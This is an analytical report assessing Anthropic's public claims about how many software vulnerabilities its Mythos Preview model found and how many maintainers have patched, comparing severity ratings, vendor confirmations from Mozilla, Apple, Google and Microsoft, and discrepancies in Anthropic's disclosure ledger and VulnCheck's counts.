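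Echo's warning applies fully to the candidates rated medium or low, but it matters less for the projection of 3,900, because Anthropic applied the rate only to findings that the model had rated high or critical. For the projection to be accurate, the 1,752 reviewed findings need to resemble the 4,450 others with the same ratings.

The confirmation rate may fall as reviewers work through the backlog. They probably started with the findings that looked most convincing as well as most severe, and a crash that anyone can reproduce is easier to confirm than a logic bug.

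The share of reviewed findings that firms confirmed has risen so far. Subtracting the May totals from the November totals leaves about 4,480 newly reviewed findings, and firms confirmed about 96% of them. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because newer models produced some of the later findings and Anthropic still chose which findings to send for review.

*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a small test of findings without human review. Pancake maintains radare2, a program for analysing software, alone and as a hobby. In October he received 372 reports from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. He could test every report and spotted no false positives.

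The scanner had attached an input that triggered each fault, so these reports were probably easier to confirm than most of the backlog. He was also checking whether the bugs were real, which is a less strict test than whether they were serious. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, applied a stricter test and decided that 19 of 34 scanner reports did not describe vulnerabilities, by VulnCheck's count.

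### Who decides what is severe

Outside firms usually agree with the model's ratings, at least for findings that reach the ledger. The November dashboard compares the two for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

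The firms' ratings match the model's exactly in 88.0% of cases and come within one level in 97.9%, almost the same as at launch. Firms agreed with 96% of the model's "high" ratings but only 56% of its "critical" ones. When they disagreed with a critical rating, they usually lowered it to high.

This comparison makes the model look better than the May review did. In May, reviewers judged 493 findings real but did not confirm the model's rating of high or critical. The November table has only 57 findings that firms lowered from high or critical to medium or low, so most of the 493 must be missing from it, unless somebody has since changed their ratings. The most likely reason is that the ledger covers only findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to severe ones. A finding that a firm has downgraded is therefore less likely to be included.

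Maintainers disagree with the model much more often. In September, Garrity compared severity ratings for the ledger findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. The comparison leaves out most findings because maintainers had not rated them. Maintainers usually give a rating when they publish a security advisory, so the sample leans towards flaws they took seriously enough to announce. The gap might be wider for the rest.

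Echo's analysis covers a smaller group, 27 findings that had CVE records by May. The model had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating under the maintainers' assessments and independent scoring. Of the 27 ratings, 13 were too high and one, for the data-processing tool jq, was too low. The number rated high or critical fell from 23 to 17, a smaller drop than in Garrity's comparison.

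Two of those cases show what the model missed:

- In Temporal, a system for running long automated tasks, the model reported a critical flaw that let an attacker control other users' tasks. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, or low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks they knew about.
- In MinIO, a storage system, the model again said critical, an outside firm said high, and the maintainers settled on medium. The attack required an administrator's access token and allowed only reading.

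In both cases the model had found a real fault but misjudged what an attacker would need to exploit it. Those requirements depend on how people install the software and whom they trust with access, which is hard to learn from the code. Anthropic similarly explains that maintainers often have their own severity rules, which Claude does not have access to when it assigns a rating.

Garrity complained in June that the ledger gives no scoring details for any of its ratings. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the model overestimates the damage, underestimates the access an attacker needs, or uses a different scale.

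Maintainers can also misjudge severity, since they know their own code best but may know less about the products other people build with it. Software vendors sometimes rate flaws too low too, as Red Hat probably did in its draft score for the Linux futex flaw. But under its disclosure policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree, so the maintainer's rating is a fair standard for judging Anthropic's headline claim.

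### Whether "thousands" holds up

The claim of "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" is well supported if an outside security firm rates the severity, and plausible but not established if the maintainers do. It is true by the model's own ratings, but that means little because the model's 6,202 findings in May included false alarms and bugs whose severity it had overrated.

The estimate based on the firms' ratings would remain in the thousands even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 high or critical flaws by May. The total would reach 2,000 if only about one in five of the 4,450 unreviewed findings were real and equally serious, a third of the rate among those already reviewed. Removing a fifth of the projected total as duplicates would still leave about 3,000.

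By November, the claim of "thousands" hardly depended on projection. Firms had confirmed 6,009 findings of all severities, and if only a third of those were high or critical, the total would be about 2,000. The actual share is probably higher, because Anthropic prioritised the most severe findings for review.

The total is less certain when it is based on the maintainers' ratings. Garrity's percentages imply that maintainers kept at most 56% of the model's high and critical ratings. If the 90.6% rate held, about 5,600 of the 6,202 findings in May would be real, and 56% of those is about 3,150. Removing a fifth as duplicates leaves about 2,500. But the 56% is an upper limit, and it comes only from flaws that maintainers had chosen to rate. If they kept the rating for fewer than about 36% of the real findings, the total would be below 2,000 even with duplicates included.

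None of this proves that Anthropic had already found thousands of vulnerabilities on 7 April. It kept scanning after the launch, and it has not said how many findings the model had rated high or critical by then. The May total came only six weeks later, so the April claim was probably true by the firms' standard, although Anthropic had much less evidence for it then than it has now.

The other half of the launch projection, "over a thousand" critical flaws, has much weaker support. Anthropic's May projection of 3,900 combined high and critical findings, so it does not show how many were critical. By November, firms had rated 1,868 of the ledger's findings and judged only 189 of them critical. The backlog may contain more, but "critical" is the rating that firms most often lowered, and maintainers accepted it for only one of the eight findings in Echo's sample.

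## What software makers report about browsers and operating systems

Anthropic's best-known claim was that it had found flaws in "every major operating system and web browser". Even a reliable total number of flaws cannot confirm that. On launch day, Anthropic named no flaw in any browser or closed-source operating system, because the makers had not yet patched any of them. Carlini and colleagues described these findings only in general terms. They had found firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones, and chains of flaws that raised a user's rights on desktop systems. One browser exploit combined four flaws to break out of two sandboxes, the restricted compartments in which browsers and operating systems run untrusted code.

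The companies that make browsers and operating systems can confirm claimed vulnerabilities because they have the source code, receive the reports and write the fixes. Google, Apple and Microsoft have a reason to speak well of Anthropic, since they got the model as Glasswing launch partners, but a company gains little by exaggerating the number of flaws in its own product. A detailed admission from one of these companies is therefore strong evidence. The lack of an admission proves little, because companies choose what to publish and can fix a flaw without revealing who or what found it.

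### How Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has published the most detailed account. In *The zero-days are numbered* (21 April 2026), it announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. Two weeks later it explained the work in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla's own engineers ran the search, so the 271 vulnerabilities are not simply the browser flaws Anthropic announced on 7 April, though the two groups may overlap.

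Mozilla had tried older language models, including GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms. Its new system gives the model part of Firefox's code, tells it that the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case that triggers it. The model can run the test case, which filters out suspected bugs that it cannot reproduce. Mozilla ran many of these searches in parallel, each on a different file, then removed duplicates and passed the remaining bugs to its engineers. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

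Anthropic said in its May update that 271 is more than ten times the number Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, which was 22. This comparison overstates the model's contribution. For Firefox 148, Mozilla was fixing bugs that Anthropic had sent it. Mozilla later built its own search system, tuned it with Opus 4.6, and switched to Mythos Preview once it had access. Mozilla credits both better models and its improved techniques for using them. It has not published a test of the two models in the same system, so outsiders cannot separate the two effects.

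Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox throughout 2025. The number rose to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April.

### How serious the Firefox flaws were

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rates a bug "high" if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A "moderate" bug would be just as serious but requires unusual and complicated steps from the victim. "Low" covers nuisances such as a harmless crash.

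Mozilla rated none of the 271 bugs "critical", but it makes no technical distinction between "high" and "critical". It reserves "critical" for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using, so a newly found bug would normally be rated "high" at most, however dangerous it was.

Mozilla's 180 high ratings do not mean there are 180 ways to take over a computer, because Mozilla generally does not build exploits to test its bugs. It rates a bug high when it sees certain symptoms, such as a write outside the permitted memory, and assumes that an attacker could exploit the bug with enough effort. Firefox also runs each website in its own sandbox, so an attacker usually needs at least one bug to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out.

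Mozilla usually keeps bug reports private for months after a fix, but it made 12 public early so that others could judge them. They include a 15-year-old bug in the code for a form label and a 20-year-old one in XSLT, a language for transforming documents. In another, which resembles the FFmpeg flaw, an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a field too small to hold the number. Years of random testing had missed it. Several of the 12 are sandbox escapes, which Mozilla says are notoriously hard to find by random testing. Mozilla calls the selection "somewhat arbitrary" and does not say which model found each bug.

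Outside researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla had locked prototypes by default instead of fixing each case separately. Mozilla found in its logs many attempts by the models to use the same route, all of which the lock blocked.

Mozilla called Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers and wrote that it had not seen any bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. These are opinions of experienced people who had worked closely with Anthropic, and Mozilla published no formal comparison. The 271 fixes are much firmer evidence, because Mozilla had to change its own code to make them.

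### Why the advisories show a different number

Mozilla groups bugs reported by its own staff into "rollups", each with a single CVE record, so its security advisories do not contain 271 separate entries. Firefox 150 had three rollups, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs.

These add up to 316, 45 more than the 271. Mozilla explains that its staff also find bugs by other means, including random testing, manual inspection and other AI models. The April total of 423 included 41 bugs from outside reporters and another 111 that Mozilla found itself. About a third of the 111 came from Mythos Preview, but Mozilla fixed them in releases other than Firefox 150. By this count, the model found just over 300 of the bugs fixed that month, or nearly three-quarters.

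Three other CVE records from that period, CVE-2026-6746, CVE-2026-6757 and CVE-2026-6758, name Anthropic. They cover bugs that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had reported to Mozilla a couple of months earlier. Mozilla treats them as separate from its own search and does not name the model used to find them.

### Firefox numbers that belong to an earlier model

In an April review of CVE records, VulnCheck found 28 Firefox records that credit Anthropic researchers "using Claude". Mozilla published 22 of them on 24 February and six on 24 March. Mythos Preview cannot have found the first 22, because Anthropic's staff only began using an early version of it on the day Mozilla published them. Mozilla attributes its 22 fixes in Firefox 148 to Opus 4.6. The six March records credit the same seven researchers in the same words, so they probably come from the same search, though the credits don't include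 a model name.

For the test that produced the launch post's 181 Firefox exploits, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mozilla had already fixed all of these flaws in Firefox 148, so the exploits did not use zero-days.

Many of the 181 successful attempts must have used the same flaw. Mozilla counted only 22 security bugs from Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148, so the exploits probably relied on at most 22 flaws. The test ran without Firefox's sandbox, and its results don't add to the number of new flaws found in the browser.

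### Apple credits Claude without naming the model

Apple has credited Claude in its security notes several times since the launch. The credits for *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5* (2026), *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5.2* and *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026) include these four flaws:

| Release | Flaw | Effect according to Apple | Credit |
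|---|---|---|---|
| macOS 26.5, 11 May | CVE-2026-28952, kernel | An app may crash the system | Calif, with Claude and Anthropic Research |
| macOS 26.5, 11 May | CVE-2026-28942, WebKit | A web page may crash Safari | Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini with Claude |
| macOS 26.5.2, 29 June | CVE-2026-43715, WebKit | A web page may corrupt memory | Nasr and Carlini with Claude |
| iOS 26.6, 27 July | CVE-2026-64757, WebKit | A web page may crash Safari | Nasr and Carlini with Claude |

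In July, Apple also thanked Nasr and Carlini, again "with Claude", for help with the storage code in WebKit, Safari's browser engine. Apple did not describe a flaw.

Apple confirms that Claude helped find real flaws in Safari and the macOS kernel, but "Claude" could mean any of Anthropic's models, not necessarily Mythos Preview. Nasr and Carlini are named on the launch post and had access to Mythos Preview, so they may well have used it to find the WebKit flaws. It is harder to tell which model Calif used, because the firm had used Opus 4.6 for its FreeBSD exploit.

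MacRumors' *Apple Alerted to macOS Security Vulnerability Uncovered With AI Tool* (2026) links Mythos Preview to macOS more directly, through a flaw that Calif found with the model. MacRumors could not tell whether this was the kernel flaw that Apple had just fixed. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Calif met Apple only that week and suggested that a fix was still to come.

The effects Apple describes are much milder than the most alarming browser finding in the launch post, a web page that let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel. Apple gives only a line or so on each flaw, so its wording may understate what a skilled attacker could do. Its macOS 26.5 notes mention Claude in the credits for only two of the nearly 80 flaws listed. According to Expert Insights' *Apple Ships WebKit Fixes Early* (2026), Apple's updates of 29 June also credited OpenAI's Codex with finding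 three WebKit flaws, and Apple knew of no attacks using any of the flaws it fixed that day.

### No known confirmation for Chrome or Windows

Google has fixed hundreds of security flaws in Chrome since the launch. It counted 370 security fixes in Chrome 151 in July (*Stable Channel Update for Desktop*, 2026), 327 in Chrome 152 in August (Google, 2026) and 230 in Chrome 153 in September (*Stable Channel Update for Desktop*, 2026).

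Readers cannot tell from these totals how many of the flaws an AI model found, or which model found them. Google credits the reporter of each flaw, so the hundreds of entries could include a credit to Anthropic, but no Chrome fix is known to have come from Mythos Preview. Google also restricts access to the details of a bug until most users have the fix, and a fix can take months. Google received a report of one critical flaw on 27 March and fixed it in August. Flaws that Anthropic reported around the launch could have taken as long to fix.

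Microsoft has said more about the model than Google has, but it has not discussed any flaw the model found. In *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026), Microsoft confirmed that it had early access to Mythos Preview and reported "substantial improvements" over earlier models on the CTI-REALM benchmark. That benchmark tests detection engineering (building ways to spot attacks), so the result is little evidence of how well the model finds flaws in Windows. Microsoft also had a commercial interest, because it offered the model to Glasswing participants through its cloud platform.

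The number of flaws Microsoft fixes each month has risen steeply. The Record's *Microsoft’s massive Patch Tuesday releases continue as AI reshapes bug discovery* reports 137 fixes in May, 206 in June, 622 in July and 419 in August. Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026) reports 973 in September, though not all outlets count Microsoft's fixes the same way.

In its May update, Anthropic quoted Microsoft's forecast that releases would "continue trending larger for some time" as evidence that companies were releasing patches faster. The forecast comes from *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), in which Microsoft also wrote that the growth was "not driven by any one model or any one change". Microsoft gave several causes, including more outside researchers, better automation and its own AI system. That system, MDASH, found 16 of the flaws fixed in May, according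 to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026).

Mythos Preview may still have contributed. The Stack's *Microsoft expands AI security tools, warns busier Patch Tuesdays are ahead* reports that by July Microsoft was using MDASH and "third-party" models to search for flaws in Windows. Microsoft did not identify the third-party models, which could have included Mythos Preview.

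Anthropic's claim about "every major" browser and operating system therefore has very uneven support from the makers:

| Software | What the maker has confirmed |
|---|---|
| Firefox | It fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found |
| Safari | It fixed flaws that people found with Claude; Apple does not name the model |
| Chrome | No known confirmation |
| macOS | It fixed a kernel flaw that Calif found with Claude; Apple does not name the model |
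| iOS | It fixed at least one flaw in the browser engine that people found with Claude |
| Windows | Microsoft tested the model; no known confirmation of a flaw |

The claim is better documented for open-source operating systems, because the developers of OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux have all published fixes for flaws that Anthropic reported. For Chrome and Windows, it still depends on Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic said the model had both found and exploited flaws in every major browser, but Mozilla's account does not confirm the exploitation in Firefox.

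### What Anthropic reports about its partners

Anthropic has published combined figures for companies that do not describe their findings individually. On 22 May, it reported that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. After one month, most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

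The numbers are consistent with each other, since ten thousand flaws across 50 partners is an average of 200 each. But Anthropic did not say who had rated the severity, how many of the flaws a person had confirmed, or how many the partners had fixed. In the open-source projects, reviewers upheld only 62.4% of the model's high and critical ratings. If the partners' total also came from the model's ratings and reviewers upheld the same share, it would fall to a little over 6,000. Partners may also have counted some flaws twice, because large companies often use the same open-source components.

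Anthropic gave a detailed count for only one partner, Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic said Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic did not publish either rate.

Cloudflare rated a fifth of its bugs high or critical severity, while Mozilla rated two-thirds of its 271 high. Cloudflare may have counted more minor bugs, its code may have had fewer serious ones, or the two companies may define "high" differently. The total of ten thousand combines ratings from 50 organisations, whose definitions may also differ, so it is a rough indication of how much the partners found.

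Anthropic's other examples are about patching. It said that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle, which sells databases and cloud services, was finding and fixing vulnerabilities "multiple times faster than before". Anthropic did not say how many of these patches fixed flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Given Microsoft's explanation for its own larger releases, other AI tools and a general increase in reports could also have produced this pattern.

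Anthropic said it could not describe the partners' findings fully without putting users at risk, and promised much more detail once the patches were widely installed. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, but a company can still publish how many findings it has confirmed and fixed, as Mozilla did within a month of the launch while keeping most of its bug reports private.

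## How many reported flaws have been patched

Anthropic publishes how many flaws it has reported to open-source projects and how many of them the projects have fixed. On 2 November 2026, its dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches. A week later, VulnCheck put the number of fixes at 217. Both 629 and 217 come from Anthropic's pages, but they are counts of different things, and 629 is the better measure of how much maintainers have repaired.

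### From candidate to advisory

The notes to the dashboard explain how Anthropic counts findings at each stage:

- A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced, before anyone has checked it.
- A finding counts as reviewed once an outside security firm has tried to reproduce it and decided whether it is real.
- It counts as reported once the maintainer has been sent the report, and as acknowledged once the maintainer has responded.
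- "Patched upstream" means that the project has released a fix since the report, whether or not anyone replied to it.
- The last total counts identifiers: CVE records and GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices that projects publish on the code-hosting site GitHub.

A finding can skip stages because Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without an outside review, and a maintainer can fix a flaw without replying or publishing an advisory. Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" once it has told the maintainer, even though the flaw is not yet public.

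In May, Anthropic attributed every finding on the dashboard to Mythos Preview. By November, the totals also included findings by other Claude models and went back to 1 November 2025, nearly four months before Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not say how many of the 629 patches fix flaws that Mythos Preview found.

| | 7 April | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
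| Candidates | Not published | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 198 | 1,900 | Not known | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | Not published | 1,726 | Not known | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | Not published | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | Not published | 281 | Not known | 680 |
| Acknowledged | Not published | 1,451 | Not known | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | Under 1% of candidates | 97 | 421 | 629 |
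| Advisories or identifiers | Not published | 88 | 462 | 733 |

The September figures come from Garrity's VulnCheck review of a newly published update. The 2,300 is the rounded sum of the 2,096 ledger entries he found marked as disclosed and the 202 marked as fixed, so it may differ slightly from Anthropic's own total.

The May and November figures in the last row count different things. The 88 in May were patched flaws with at least one advisory. The 733 in November are identifiers, including some for flaws without a patch, and a flaw with both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory is counted twice. One GitHub advisory for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, covers three separate findings. The 733 therefore cannot be converted into a number of flaws or fixes.

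No later update seems to have been published. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave 5,087 flaws reported and 629 patched. The more than 18,000 issues in its headline were in Anthropic's own systems and are not part of the open-source count.

### Two patch rates

By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or about 12%. The patched flaws made up about 1.7% of all 37,966 candidates.

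The 12% rate is the right rate for judging how much of the reported work is finished. It is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work because it includes reports that arrived days before the count. It also includes reports that maintainers rejected or do not intend to act on, which the dashboard does not total separately, so an unpatched report does not always mean that a fix is pending.

The patch rate can also fall while maintainers work steadily. It rose from 6% in May to roughly 18% in early September, then fell to 12% because Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 2,800 while the number of patches grew by 208.

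So far, 1.7% of the candidate flaws flagged by the model have led to a patch. This rate is the closest match to the launch figure of under 1%, which Carlini and colleagues calculated from "potential vulnerabilities". It cannot be used to judge maintainers, because most candidates have never reached them. If Anthropic scanned twice as much code, the rate could fall by half even if the number of fixed flaws stayed the same.

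Anthropic has also not yet reported many confirmed bugs to maintainers, which it attributes to limited capacity. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this review. That gap of about 4,150 was up from about 1,260 in May. Some of the 4,150 may be duplicates or flaws the projects already knew about, but the maintainers cannot be blamed for not fixing the rest.

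Most of these findings do not seem to be in the ledger either. The ledger is supposed to list everything Anthropic has reported or plans to report, but VulnCheck found only 193 entries for flaws not yet reported to a maintainer. If thousands of confirmed flaws are missing, outsiders will have no hash to check them against later.

### High and critical flaws in May

Anthropic has published separate patch totals for serious flaws only once in its written updates, on 22 May. It estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75 (14%). Public advisories had been issued for 65 of the patched flaws. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of the same severity.

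Maintainers had patched 97 flaws at that point, 75 of them serious. They had patched only 22 of the 1,066 less serious flaws reported, or 2%. They may have started with the most dangerous flaws. Anthropic had also passed on most of the less serious reports without vetting them, so maintainers had more checking to do before they could fix those flaws.

Anthropic also wrote that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, which would explain how it fits with a patch rate of 14%. Suppose a project receives four reports on the same day, fixes one after 10 days and another after 18, and still has the other two open two months later. The average time to patch is 14 days, although half the flaws remain. Averages taken early in a programme leave out the slowest repairs because those have not happened yet. The two-week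 figure shows that maintainers can patch some serious flaws quickly, but it does not predict how long the rest will take.

### Anthropic's explanations for the low count

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count: many reports were recent, it had probably missed some fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. The November totals can be used to test all three.

Anthropic said it was still early in the 90-day disclosure window and that it expected many more patches soon. The number of patches later rose from 97 to 629. But the window for everything reported by 22 May had closed by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 reports, which is very unlikely, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch in November. That share would be somewhat lower if many of them were duplicates. Timing better explains the lack of patches for newer reports.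 More than half of the reports in the November total had arrived since the update Garrity reviewed in early September, so they were less than 90 days old.

Anthropic's actions suggest that some serious flaws have taken too long to patch. On 16 November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days to fix overdue high and critical flaws, but did not say how many there were. Those flaws had already passed a 90-day limit, which Zorz notes is three times as long as the new one.

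Anthropic's count misses some patches, but probably too few to explain much of why the number is so low. Some projects fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic uses Claude to search for those patches. In May, nine of the 97 known patches had no advisory. Anthropic may have missed others, since such fixes are hard to find. But if even half of the 5,087 reported flaws had been fixed, it would have missed about 1,900 patches, three for every one it found. That is unlikely, because Anthropic knows which project each flaw is in and has a description of the flaw.

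The totals are most consistent with maintainers being overloaded. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, but at least 3,000 of those had no known patch. The share of reports with any response had fallen from 91% in May to 71%. Not all of the 3,000 are necessarily unfinished work, because maintainers may have decided that some reports needed no fix.

In May, Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product for companies, had used an earlier model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic said these patches came faster than open-source ones largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive private reports from outside. The comparison is loose because Anthropic did not say how serious the companies' flaws were, but it suggests that writing a patch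 is not always what causes the delay.

### Why VulnCheck counts 217

VulnCheck counted 217 ledger entries marked "fixed". Its November analysis, also by Garrity, presents this as the number of fixes the whole project has produced. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) brought that number to a wider audience and described it as less than 0.5% of all findings. The correct figure is 0.57%. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment by publication.

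The ledger is a list of individual findings, while the 629 is a total of all the patches Anthropic knows about. Anthropic can count a patched flaw in the total while still withholding its details, as it normally does for 45 days so that users have time to update. The ledger's status labels seem to follow the same schedule, with an entry changing from "disclosed" to "fixed" only when Anthropic opens it. The dashboard's notes do not define "fixed", so this is an inference, but the arithmetic supports it:

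| Status in the ledger, 2 November | Entries, by VulnCheck's count |
|---|---|
| Disclosed (reported to the maintainer) | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Pre-disclosure (not yet reported) | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The entries marked "disclosed" and "fixed" add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 flaws Anthropic says it has reported. If 629 of those flaws have patches and 217 are marked "fixed", almost all of the other 412 patched flaws must be marked "disclosed".

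The CVE records have a similar gap. Anthropic counted 230 in November but named only 95 on the dashboard. It says that, for the others, either the flaw's disclosure window is still open or the issuing body has not published the record. VulnCheck counted 442 CVE records credited to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low a total for fixes, although its count includes work outside the ledger.

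But the usual 45-day wait explains only about half of the gap. Anthropic knew of 421 patches when Garrity reviewed the dashboard in early September. The wait had ended for all of those by 2 November, yet the ledger showed only 217 fixed entries. At least 200 patched flaws seem to have stayed undisclosed for longer than Anthropic's normal schedule. Its policy permits a longer wait for patches that are hard to install or affect many systems, and it may also have been slow to update the ledger. Anthropic has not said which applies.

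### Whether fixes have stalled

Garrity wrote in November that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and "fixed just 15 more", and Poireault quotes his conclusion that "fixes have stalled". Ledger entries marked "fixed" did rise by 15, from 202 to 217, but the number of patches Anthropic knew about rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629.

Maintainers have kept patching at about the same pace. The number of patched flaws rose by roughly three a day between 22 May and early September, and has risen by three or four a day since then. These daily figures are approximate because the dates are when Anthropic counted the patches, not when projects released them.

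As Garrity says, the gap between discovery and repair has widened. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,900 in early September to about 4,460 in November. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace up to then. The backlog is not shrinking. Since May, the model has produced about 15,000 more candidates, many of which may be duplicates or false alarms, while the total reported to maintainers has grown by about 3,500.

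The charge of stalling fits the ledger. Anthropic opened only 15 more fixed entries in about two months, when some 200 patched flaws were already past the usual wait. VulnCheck even overstates how much Anthropic has disclosed when it says that all 7,349 ledger entries have been "made public". Most of them show only a hash, some dates, a status and severity ratings, without naming the software.

VulnCheck and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this dispute. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, and Garrity's September analysis ends by inviting readers to try VulnCheck's products. Readers who come to distrust Anthropic's records, or to worry about large numbers of unsorted flaws, are potential customers. Anthropic benefits commercially from showing that its model leads to fixes. It is also the only source for the figure of 629, which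 outsiders cannot check patch by patch while most of the entries are closed.

### Gaps and errors in the ledger

Garrity's complaints about record-keeping are better supported than his count of fixes. In June, the dashboard showed 88 advisories, while the ledger showed only 27 fixed findings. The ledger gave CVE numbers for only 14 vulnerabilities, although Garrity says every vulnerability it covered had one. For example, it left out the CVE number for a flaw in Ghost, a publishing system, even though Ghost's advisory included it. Anthropic has since added that number to the dashboard.

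By September, Anthropic had three lists whose counts did not match. The main ledger included 82 CVE records, while the separate CVE list had 70. The ledger also included 77 GitHub advisories, while the separate advisory list had 49. Garrity suspected that an AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough, but he offered no evidence beyond the mismatches.

He also noticed that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by then, each time in bulk, so an entry's listed opening date could differ from the day readers could first see it. Checking whether Anthropic met a deadline against those dates could therefore give the wrong answer. In November he reported an apparent bug that inflates the number of entries marked "disclosed".

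Projects had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's definition of "patched upstream" covers only patches released after the report, so none of the 18 belongs in the total of 629. Anthropic has not said whether it excluded them, but including them would change the total very little.

VulnCheck's November post also contains an error, giving the number of duplicates as 1,654 in one place and 1,670 in another. Only 1,654 fits the ledger's total of 7,349.

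### Why some totals fell in November

The dashboard's totals for flaws reported, flaws acknowledged, and flaws Anthropic had reported directly were lower on 2 November than on 2 October. Anthropic says many reported findings turned out to duplicate its other findings, so it marked them in the ledger and stopped counting them. It also stopped counting some findings it had withdrawn.

Anthropic does not say how far the totals fell, but the number of direct reports gives some idea. In October, according to Poireault, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The November dashboard shows 3,225 direct reports. The difference is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger, which rose from two to 1,654 between September and November. Most of the duplicates therefore probably came from reports that maintainers had already received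 and no outside firm had checked.

Anthropic was right to remove the duplicates, because one fix resolves every report of the same flaw, but removing them also raised the patch rate. If maintainers had received all 1,654 duplicates and Anthropic had kept counting them, the November rate would have been about 9% instead of 12%. The November total is also not quite comparable with earlier totals, which probably include duplicates that Anthropic had not yet noticed.

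Withdrawn entries rose from 245 to 419 over the same two months. Anthropic has not published how many of the 419 were retractions, the only kind of withdrawal that could mean the model was wrong.

### From an upstream patch to a protected user

A flaw counts as patched upstream once the project itself has released a fix. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that this "does not guarantee that those patches have been widely installed", and none of the totals there show how many patches have been installed.

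The delay can be long for software that people use without knowing it. Billions of devices use the cryptography library wolfSSL, in which Mythos Preview found the flaw that let an attacker forge certificates. The dashboard could count this flaw as patched once wolfSSL released its fix, but the owner of an affected device had to wait for the manufacturer to include the new version in an update, and then install that update. Some manufacturers no longer support older devices, so owners of those devices may never get one.

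A patch shows attackers where to look for the flaw, so Anthropic waits before publishing full technical details, and shortening the wait in 2027 carries some risk for people who update slowly. In May, Anthropic urged developers to be more persistent with users who still run vulnerable versions and advised companies to spend less time testing patches before installing them.

A flaw counted as patched may remain unfixed for some users. FreeBSD fixed its flaw within a week of Carlini's report, about half the average patch time Anthropic gave in May for high and critical flaws. But users of TrueNAS CORE, a storage system built on older FreeBSD versions, may never receive the fix.

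## What maintainers say about the reports

Maintainers do the work that the reports cause, so they can judge whether the reports are worth it. Patch totals cannot show this. The maintainers' accounts are less useful for judging the whole programme, because Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects by 2 November, and the detailed accounts known so far come from a handful of them. Anthropic selected some of the quotes for a product launch. Others come from maintainers who blog often, and maintainers overwhelmed by reports may have no time to write about them.

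### The first scan of curl

Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer tool curl and works on it full time, gives the fullest account. Curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, and has an estimated 30 billion installations.

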